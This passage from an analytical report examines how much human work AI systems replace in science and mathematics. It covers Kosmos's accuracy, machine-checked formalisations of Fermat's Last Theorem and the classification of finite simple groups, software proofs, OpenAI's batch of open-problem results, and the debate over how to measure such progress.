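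Most of the analyses also contribute nothing to the final reports. Each report draws on the work of eight or nine agents, so four reports use at most 36 of the 202. Counting only those would reduce the 4.1 months to about three weeks. That count is probably too strict, because people also follow leads that come to nothing. But an experienced scientist would skip some of the leads Kosmos follows.

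The 4.1 months is a total across many smaller tasks, so it does not show that Kosmos can do a single task that takes a person four months. Rodriques and Hinks argue from the six-month figure that METR's measurements of task length are too simple, and that the longest task an AI can do depends heavily on the kind of work. They are right that it varies, but Kosmos is weak evidence for a horizon of months. Agents within a cycle work in parallel, so the longest possible chain in a 20-cycle run is 20 analyses, or 40 hours of human work at 2 hours each. That would still be far longer than the horizon of about 2 hours METR measured for GPT-5, but METR's figure comes with a success rate and the 40-hour figure does not. Edison often runs Kosmos several times on the same goal because some runs pursue statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant results.

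### How many of the statements were right

To test accuracy, expert evaluators checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements correct. The share was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% (23 of 28) for those based on the literature and 57.9% (11 of 19) for interpretations, which combine results into a conclusion.

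Some errors were simple. In one analysis, Kosmos apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a weak correlation look very strong. Others were errors of judgement. Kosmos reported that the share of a certain type of fat in the brain was 31.0% in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, and interpreted this as an adaptation to cold. The evaluator doubted that the difference meant anything, partly because untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%.

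The calculation counts 4.1 months for reading and analysis, the two things Kosmos does most accurately, and no time for interpretation. But a finding is only worth months of work if its conclusion is right. The true accuracy of conclusions may be lower than 57.9%, because the evaluators had to assume the results behind each interpretation were correct. If errors in analysis and interpretation are independent, a conclusion that depends on one analysis has about a 50% chance (0.855 × 0.579) of being sound. This estimate is rough because the sample included only 19 interpretations.

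The evaluators also did not assess whether the analyses Kosmos ran were worthwhile. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that Kosmos treats statistical significance as if it were scientific value.

Someone also has to find the errors. Each report contains about 25 claims, so a run produces 75 to 100, of which 15 to 21 would be wrong at the measured rate. If checking a claim takes an hour, checking them all takes about two weeks of work. The run would still save a lot of time if its findings were worth six months of work, but if none were useful, the time spent checking would be wasted.

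Later descriptions sometimes omit these qualifications. Edison Scientific's *Accelerating Science at Scale* claims that Kosmos does six months of research in a day "with 80% reproducibility". But the 80% includes interpretations, which evaluators judged on their logic and did not try to reproduce. FutureHouse, the non-profit laboratory that Edison grew out of, claims on its website that its AI scientist can do in a day what takes human scientists six months.

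### A reproduced finding about cooled brains

In the first of the paper's seven discoveries, Kosmos worked with data from an unpublished study of mice. Researchers had activated brain cells that control body temperature, which put the mice into a state similar to hibernation. The mice suffered less brain damage after an injury if they cooled down, but not if they were kept warm. To find out why, the researchers measured small molecules in the brains of 17 mice.

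Kosmos received these measurements and was asked to identify metabolic changes that could explain the protection. It found the largest changes in nucleotides, which carry energy in cells and are the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The raw ingredients for making nucleotides had become scarcer, while the finished nucleotides had become more plentiful. Kosmos concluded that the cold brains were recycling old material, which takes less energy than making nucleotides from scratch.

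The researchers had reached the same conclusion. Nine of the 15 molecules that Kosmos ranked highest were also in their top 15, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical. Any correct calculation on the same data would give nearly the same sizes, so that match is less impressive. Choosing the right pattern to explain was harder, though the goal given to Kosmos already included the fact that the protection depended on cooling.

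Unlike the researchers, Kosmos also tried to rule out that the brains were making new nucleotides. Mitchener and colleagues consider the attempt inconclusive because the data show how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast the brains were making it.

### A new explanation for vulnerable neurons

Mitchener and colleagues present only the seventh discovery as new and clinically relevant. In Alzheimer's disease, tangles of a protein called tau appear early in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region important for memory. Kosmos had to suggest why neurons in this region are so vulnerable, using data on gene activity in the brains of mice of different ages.

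Kosmos found that a gene for a flippase, an enzyme that keeps certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane, became less active with age in the vulnerable neurons. It tested whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined too. When one of these fats reaches the outside of a cell, it signals the brain's immune cells to consume the cell. Genes involved in this process had become more active in the immune cells, so Kosmos proposed that immune cells consume ageing neurons after the neurons lose their flippases.

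The scientists who had produced the data had not made this connection. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of mouse data, though the changes were smaller, and a similar decline in human brains at an early stage of Alzheimer's. For these checks, they had Edison's own analysis agent test Kosmos's claim five times on each dataset. The agent's results supported the claim every time on the mouse data and four times out of five on the human data. An agent of the same kind may repeat Kosmos's mistakes, so this is weaker support than an analysis by outside scientists.

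No one had yet shown that the fat appears on the outside of these neurons, or that immune cells eat the neurons because of it. Edison was testing the idea in the laboratory when it announced Kosmos. The result was therefore a plausible hypothesis, and the six-month estimate covers only the work needed to reach it.

### An outside audit of three hypotheses

Outside scientists have tested Kosmos on other questions. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) had it analyse public data on how cells and patients respond to radiation, then compared three of its hypotheses with results for randomly chosen genes.

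Kosmos's first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. In the four cell lines available, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction. About three quarters of random sets of five genes had a correlation at least as strong, so Nusrat and Nusrat rejected the hypothesis.

The second hypothesis was that two genes might predict how breast cancer cells react. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the response across 16 cell lines. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched that. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a well-supported discovery, which may overstate the evidence, because they used the same data as Kosmos, and anyone who searches thousands of genes will find a few with a correlation this strong by chance.

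Kosmos also proposed a set of 12 genes to predict which prostate cancers return after treatment. Given two patients, the set correctly predicted whose cancer would return first about 61% of the time. This was better than 98% of random gene sets, but the difference in risk between patients was not unusually large, so Nusrat and Nusrat called the result uncertain.

One good result in three is a much lower rate than 79.4%, but the sample is tiny and the two figures measure different things. Most of the statements in a report can be right even if its main hypothesis is wrong. Neither study gives a comparable rate for human work, and a laboratory could also spend six months on a hypothesis that turns out to be false.

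### Later uses and rival systems

Edison Scientific's staff have since directed Kosmos in building a model that reads drawings of molecules in patents. The company calls this an example of an AI scientist speeding up one small part of drug discovery. It also says that other companies can have Kosmos run continuously on their internal data. If each day of running equaled six months of human work, a system running all year would do over 180 years of research.

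Other developers make similar comparisons. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, November 2026) presents OpenScientist, which they say completes in minutes analyses that take people months. Roberts also co-wrote the Kosmos paper. Experts evaluated OpenScientist on five case studies, including a model that used proteins in patients' blood to predict how long they would survive. The model worked on patients whose data had been kept hidden. This is stronger evidence of a correct result than an expert's opinion of a report, but it doesn't show how long people would have needed to build the model.

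An earlier comparison involved Google's AI co-scientist, which suggests hypotheses but does not perform or analyse experiments. Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days*, quoting Live Science, reports that the system reached the same answer as José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who had spent ten years on how some bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The two days and the ten years cover different work. The team's ten years presumably included the experiments that showed the answer was right, while the AI produced the idea in response to a question the team already knew how to ask.

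Faster testing would make such hypotheses more valuable. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist Really Discover Knowledge*, see great potential in connecting AI scientists to automated laboratories, but only "early shoots" so far. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why progress may be slower in biomedicine than in mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost. A biomedical experiment is slow and expensive, and often gives only a partial answer. If Kosmos produces six months' worth of hypotheses every day, laboratories will be able to test only a small fraction of them.

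## Machine-checked proofs and the person-years they replace

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof if someone writes it out in enough detail in a programming language such as Lean or Rocq. Mathematicians call this formalising the proof. A formal proof has to derive everything from basic axioms, including the steps that journal proofs skip because experts find them obvious and the results they take from earlier papers.

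In Lean, a small proof checker called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from results the kernel has already accepted, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. Checkers can have bugs, so careful teams also run a second, independently written checker. A bug in Lean, since fixed, let through a bogus proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

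A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. If someone instead wrote that, for every such $n$, *some* $a$, $b$ and $c$ fail to satisfy the equation, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because setting all three to 1 gives $1+1\neq 1$.

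A person therefore still has to read the statement, which can be long. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) had to define 26 exceptional groups just to state the classification of finite simple groups. For software, the statement describes what the program should do and the machine it runs on. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing such descriptions has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proving.

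### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise it, with a five-year grant of £1 million, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard compares the job to formalising the roughly 150 pages that Wiles and Richard Taylor wrote, but not the papers they cite. He and at least five collaborators spent most of 2025 on a single result that mathematicians had known since the 1960s.

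Claude formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional advice on priorities, but no mathematics.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could prove one open statement from the statements it depends on without understanding the rest. Other agents usually checked first that the statement was true, to avoid work on a false one.

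The agents were poor at estimating how long their own work would take. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's log of the run, records that on the fifth morning they planned one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur. By that evening they had finished the part they needed. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took a little over two hours.

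Anthropic then recompiled the proof as one project, confirmed with a separate tool that it proved the intended statement, and ran a second checker. Buzzard also checked for cheating by inspecting about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, and concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles. Its length is usually put at 15,000 pages, though some say it is closer to 10,000, according to Scientific American.

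*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The company's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean. For comparison, the formal proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark from 2005, has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

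People seem to have been more involved in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, including several mathematicians. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

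### 123 software libraries and the seL4 kernel

The same method can prove things about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

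The usual human comparison is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

But the seL4 proof shows that the code meets its specification, while the library proofs establish much less. They start from fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. These proofs don't show that a library's output is correct, so a sorting function that returned its input unsorted could pass.

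EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover 239 particular tests, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux. Code that those tests never run could still crash.

### Converting the proofs into person-years

Buzzard's grant gives a rough human rate for mathematics. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £1 million pays for 10 person-years. Spread over 150 pages, that is 15 pages per person-year. This rate is based on a plan rather than a measured result, and it leaves out unpaid help.

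An earlier project suggests that the rate is reasonable. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years, ending in 2012, formalising a 255-page proof that forms an early part of the classification. If the team averaged three full-time people, it formalised 14 pages per person-year, and the rate was lower if the team was larger.

At 15 pages per person-year, formalising the classification would take 670 to 1,000 person-years, depending on whether it has 10,000 pages or 15,000. A human team might have needed less effort, because it could have worked from the shorter proof that group theorists have been writing for decades, whereas Axiom formalised the original.

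The page count for Fermat is less certain, because the agents also had to formalise much of the work that Wiles relied on. Buzzard puts it at thousands of pages. Axiom's proof has about 2,900 lines of Lean per page of the original. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes a later formalisation of a 7,500-page reference work on geometry, with about 2,100 lines per page. At those densities, 13 million lines correspond to 4,500 to 6,100 pages. With a minimum of 2,000 pages and a maximum of 6,100, Fermat would require roughly 130 to 400 person-years.

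At 20 person-years each, verifying the libraries would take 2,460 person-years. But the seL4 figure of 20 includes developing new methods, and the seL4 team expected another similar kernel to take only about six. At six each, the total would be 738 person-years, still for full correctness. If proving the absence of crashes takes a tenth of the work, the total drops to about 74, but nobody has measured that fraction.

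The other possible approach is to count lines. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, which gives much higher totals.

| Project | Person-years, from pages or comparison with seL4 | Person-years, from lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 130–400 | 1,300 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 670–1,000 | 4,300 |
| 123 software libraries | 70–2,500 | 18,000 |

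The line counts are misleading because agents write far more than people would. About a fifth of the lines in the Fermat proof files are exact copies of lines elsewhere in the project. The library proofs average 600,000 lines per program, three times as many as seL4's, but prove a weaker property. Proof length also varies among human projects. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives 8 lines of proof per line of code for CompCert, a verified compiler, while seL4 has 23.

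### Why the count is cleaner here

The ranges for the two mathematical projects are wide, but they are better supported than the figures for AlphaFold or Kosmos. People have formalised proofs before, so the estimates can start from a human rate. A formal proof either passes the checker or doesn't, so the total needs no discount for results that turn out to be wrong.

Checking takes very little human time too. In section 1, the time needed for review limited how much an AI could speed up an expert's work. Here, a reviewer has to read only the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is. Even if all 31 contributors had worked on the classification on each of the 24 days, the total would be 744 working days, or a little over three person-years. This excludes the time spent building Axiom's system, which can also be used for other projects.

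The human and machine products differ, though. Buzzard's project is writing general results for Mathlib, Lean's main community library, for other mathematicians to use. Claude proved restricted versions of several famous theorems, only as general as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required. Its proof is also hard to maintain. When Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Lean, a quarter of the proof files changed. The Stacks Project formalisation is meant to be a reusable library, so this weakness may not last.

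These person-years are not time saved, either. Buzzard's grant requires contributions to Mathlib and a document that helps people explore a modern version of the proof, and that work still has to be done. Nobody had a funded plan to spend 1,000 person-years on the classification.

### How agents got through such a long chain

The invoice example in section 1 showed how quickly small risks add up when each step depends on the one before. The final Fermat proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each attempt at a theorem had a 50% chance of success and nobody could detect failures, the chance of getting them all right would be effectively zero. With a checker, agents can repeat the failures. If every theorem is provable and the attempts are independent, $k$ theorems with a success rate of $p$ take

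$$\frac{k}{p}$$

attempts on average. Here that is about 59,000, which is a lot of computing but quite feasible. At list prices, The Next Web estimates, the text the agents generated would have cost about $300,000.

Between 130 and 400 person-years comes to one to three working days per theorem. That is within METR's 27-hour horizon, so the Fermat proof doesn't imply that Claude can handle a single task lasting centuries. It supports Ngo's claim that people can split very long projects into parts that don't require a view of the whole, at least when a checker catches mistakes and a shared plan makes the parts fit together.

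The agents also began with much of that plan, because they followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of the proof, which already set out the main steps. Wiles had to find those steps, and then spent a year repairing a gap that a reviewer had noticed in the first version. Buzzard, who was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, wrote that the formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics. The 11 days therefore replace the work of translating and checking the proof, but none of the work of discovering it.

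### What formalising found

Translating a proof can still uncover problems that readers have missed. Axiom found 34 significant places where its proof had to depart from the published one, as well as many minor errors such as misprints and missing conditions. The most serious departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong.

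Huxiu traces the error to a claim in a 1986 proof by John Walter, to which the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to find another argument, which used ideas Solomon had published in 1976 and required a new theorem. This part of the project was more than translation, so a rate in pages per year is a poor guide to how long people would have taken. They would first have had to notice the error, which had been in print for 40 years.

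The software project found hundreds of previously unnoticed bugs, according to OpenNET, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Fuzz testing had missed these bugs because it can try only a small sample of possible inputs, while a proof has to cover every input within its limits.

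## Open mathematical problems attempted by the thousand

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem followed an existing human proof. An open problem has no known solution, and nobody can say in advance how long it would take to find one. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers, in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects.

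OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) classifies 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, or about 234 problems solved and 100 solved in part. The model therefore made progress on 9.3% of the problems it attempted and fully solved 5.9%.

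OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. One contained a sign error, and the other two used a construction from that paper. Fourteen others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. They count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. In November, the Xena Project, Buzzard's blog on formal proof, put the share of papers with checkable proof code at about 45%.

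### How hard the 4,000 problems were

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) complain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements of problems solved by AI are usually "a numerator without a denominator", because companies announce successes and not failures. OpenAI did give a denominator this time, but 372 out of 4,000 is still hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the 4,000 problems were.

Suppose a model solves 30% of problems that few people have worked on and 3% of problems that many specialists have tried. On a list of 933 neglected problems and 3,067 well-studied ones, it would solve about 280 + 92 = 372. If all 4,000 were neglected, it would solve 1,200, and if all were well studied, 120. The choice of problems can therefore change the same model's count by up to a factor of ten.

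Leech and colleagues contrast OpenAI's 9.3% success rate with the 45% the company had announced earlier. Its models had presumably not become worse, so the fall probably reflects harder problems or less computing power per problem.

The problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős show how much selection matters. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. AI had already solved a number of the others. Many of these were obscure and needed only a small change to a well-known technique. Bloom estimated that only three to five were both difficult and important.

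Bloom then picked 68 open conjectures that seemed especially hard and interesting, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and accepted only proofs or disproofs in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier agent that settled 9 of 353 statements of Erdős problems, or 2.5%. This rate is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 2.9%, because the 353 were all the statements that contributors to an open-source library had formalised, including parts and variants of problems. The agent unambiguously settled only four whole problems.

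Epoch AI also made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some of them with larger budgets. The model disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four. It settled three more in some attempts but not others, and failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures. As with METR's software tasks, success depended more on the problem than on luck. The extra attempts raised the number of conjectures settled from two to five, but the cost rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000.

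By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is a quarter of a list meant to be difficult, solved in about two months. This result is better evidence of progress than the 372, because Bloom chose the 68 before anyone knew which ones AI would solve.

### How much the results matter

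Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them is a faster way to calculate the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes a number of steps proportional to $n\log n$ for $n$ data points. The new one takes

$$n(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$$

All else being equal, this would save less than a trillionth of the steps on a billion data points. The result matters to theorists because it shows $n\log n$ is not the limit. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all these papers could use them to do many new things, some of practical value.

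Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as "Fields Medal level". They also count 90 solutions to problems on a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. If the model attempted all 500, it made progress on 18% of them, compared with only 8% of the others. The most important problems are unlikely to be the easiest, so the ranking may favour the kind of problem that AI can solve.

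The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, objecting that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson disagrees, and notes that the association does not speak for the whole profession. The objection is weaker for these problems than for a billion soil proteins that no laboratory meant to study, because mathematicians had posed the problems wanting answers, even if many wanted to find them themselves.

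### Navier–Stokes and 440 years of machine time

A month before the release, OpenAI had solved one famous problem in a very different way. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the speed of the fluid becomes infinite. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Credit for the method is disputed, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.

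If all the agents ran for the whole time, the total was

$$10{,}000\times 88=880{,}000\ \text{agent-hours}$$

The agents worked about 880,000 hours in under four days, which equals 440 years of full-time work for one person at about 2,000 hours a year. That doesn't necessarily mean they did 440 years' worth of mathematics.

But the 440 years measure machine time, like the agent-workdays that OpenAI counts for its researchers. If OpenAI had run 20,000 agents and half of them had only repeated the work of the others, the total would be 880 years for the same proof. A more efficient system would have found the proof in fewer hours and looked less impressive by this measure. The total also doesn't show how much a person can do in an hour. A person might have needed a few years to work out the details if they already had the main idea, and might never have finished without it.

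Machine time is not a good guide to importance either. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. If the failed attempts took just as long, all 4,000 problems took 12,000 hours, or six working years. On these numbers, one other problem took 73 times as long as the 4,000 combined, though an hour of ChatGPT Pro may not involve the same amount of computing as an agent-hour. At least three of the 4,000 led to results of the highest importance.

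The time people have spent on unsuccessful work on a problem sets a rough lower limit on the human effort a solution would have taken, but no upper limit. People had worked on Navier–Stokes for decades without finding the proof, and those decades don't show how much longer they would have needed.

Suppose 100 mathematicians each spend a year on a problem and none succeeds. If every year of work has the same chance $r$ of success, the probability of 100 failures is about $e^{-100r}$, which is above 5% as long as $r$ is below 3%. The failures are therefore consistent with a problem that takes 34 person-years on average, one that takes 34,000, or one that people could never solve.

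In practice the chance also changes over time, because later mathematicians have better tools. The number of years a problem has been open may also have little to do with how much anyone worked on it. Erdős posed the first problem on Bloom's list in 1931. GPT-6 Astra disproved it 95 years later, in 27 hours and for $405, but nobody had spent 95 years trying.

### The last 826 of 22 million questions

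People often report progress on a project made up of millions of small questions as a percentage. This can be even more misleading than counting open problems, where each problem at least counts as one.

The mathematician Terence Tao started such a project, the Equational Theories Project, in September 2024. It concerns operations that combine any two elements of a set into one, as addition does with numbers. Write the operation as $\diamond$. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as $x\diamond y=y\diamond x$, which means that the order doesn't matter. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for every ordered pair, whether an operation that obeys the first law must also obey the second. This gives

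$$4{,}694\times 4{,}693=22{,}028{,}942$$

yes-or-no questions.

One of them is whether an operation that satisfies $x\diamond y=y\diamond x$ must also satisfy $(x\diamond y)\diamond z=x\diamond(y\diamond z)$. It need not. If $x\diamond y$ is the average of $x$ and $y$, the first equation holds but the second fails, because $(0\diamond 0)\diamond 4=2$ and $0\diamond(0\diamond 4)=1$.

Computers could answer most of the questions quickly because a single example settles many of them. If an operation obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, then none of the 100 implies any of the 4,594, which answers 459,400 questions. Positive answers also yield further answers, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Volunteers searched through small operations by computer and used automatic theorem provers, which long predate language models.

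On 12 October, 17 days after the start, the project was 99.996% complete, and only 826 questions still lacked a formal answer. At the average rate up to then, about 1.3 million questions a day, the rest would have taken less than a minute.

The last 826 questions took about six months. The project finished in April 2025, roughly 200 days after it began, and had passed 99.996% of questions settled in less than a tenth of that time. The answer to all 826 was no, but proving it for many of them required an infinite or very large counterexample that people had to design by hand. The six months overstates the time spent searching for answers, because part of it was spent writing up in Lean what the volunteers had already worked out on paper. Even so, the percentage of questions settled was almost no guide to how much work remained.

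Estimating human time in bulk would have the same fault. At ten minutes per question, the whole project comes to about 1,800 working years and the last 826 questions to three and a half weeks, yet most of the real effort went into those last questions. A question that follows automatically from another answer takes far less than ten minutes, while one that needs a new construction takes far more.

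The same caution applies to OpenAI's 4,000 problems. The model made progress on the 372 that were easiest for it, so there is no reason to expect another 372 from the same model with the same effort. A better model might solve many more, as happened with Bloom's 68, but we can't predict how many from the 9.3%.

### Grading problems before anyone has solved them

Mathematicians can try to judge in advance how hard and how important a problem is. Epoch AI asked them to do this for its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. The solution to each is something a computer can check, such as a polynomial with a particular property. The problems come from mathematicians' own research, and people had tried and failed to solve them.

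Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts the problems into four levels of importance. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area but attract little attention outside it. A "major advance" would interest people across a broad field such as number theory, and a "breakthrough" would interest most mathematicians.

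For the pilot version of *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed problems to estimate how long the person most capable of solving each one would have to work, full-time, to have a 50% chance of success. Their guesses ranged from one to four weeks to three to ten years. This resembles how METR defines a time horizon, except that nobody has solved these problems. Because the estimates assume the most capable person, an ordinary specialist could take far longer, as METR's contractors did on unfamiliar code.

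The contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise. Daniel Litt, one of the benchmark's three editors, doubts the whole idea of measuring problems by human time. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he points out that the best students have about an hour and a half for each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high schoolers. Many professional mathematicians would take longer because they would have less practice and motivation. The time therefore depends on who is solving the problem and how motivated they are, as well as on how hard it is.

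Some of the problems may also have no solution of the kind Epoch AI asks for, in which case no amount of human time would be enough to solve them. Epoch AI puts the share of such problems at between 10% and 40%, based on very rough guesses.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first AI solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, on a problem in the lowest category. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that several other models could also solve it at least some of the time. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it did not meet the minimum standard of importance.

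Two bigger results followed in August. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Huang and colleagues found a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M₂₃, a result Epoch AI had classed as a major advance. Epoch AI first marked the problem as solved by humans because the team could not separate its own reasoning from the AI's. The other result was a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Epoch AI provisionally credited this to AI, although three people had worked on it with Claude.

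By September, people who directed an AI step by step had produced several other solutions that they probably would not have found without it. Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" category for these solutions, and suggests counting them as AI solutions if a study allows only two categories. Counting them this way is reasonable for tracking what has become possible with AI, but wrong for a human-time equivalent, which should exclude the work that people did.

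One problem on the list amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that every space that matches a four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in papers dated 4 December 2026.

Expert predictions about which problems AI would solve have not held for long. Dan Romik, another of the editors, predicted in the benchmark's editorial commentary that for at least a year AI breakthroughs would be fairly short and mostly consist of counterexamples or rare objects. Leech and colleagues classed only 21% of OpenAI's October results as counterexamples. Romik's prediction was about breakthroughs, not all results, so it may still hold, but the range of problems AI can solve has clearly widened.

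Bloom, the third editor, warns that mathematicians have often misjudged how hard a problem is and found out only when somebody produced a surprisingly simple proof. A grade given in advance can therefore be wrong, but nobody can lower it just because a machine later solved the problem.

### The medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, 2026), and it attracted over 7,000 signatures within a week. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (KIberblick, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*,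 2026).

Twenty-five Fields medalists argue that famous problems are landmarks because a person who solved one had usually found a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then simplified it until students could learn it, which sometimes took decades. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, describes the medalists' fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They object that companies announce some solutions too quickly for anyone to pick out the new ideas or credit earlier work, and that students lose problems that would have trained them. In iNews24, Um Sang-il of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science makes a related complaint about people who have AI attempt many problems at once and solve a few, without understanding the answers.

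If the medallists are right, the number of solved problems used to be a fair measure of progress only because people had to understand something to solve them. A count of AI solutions doesn't guarantee that people have understood anything, even if every proof is correct.

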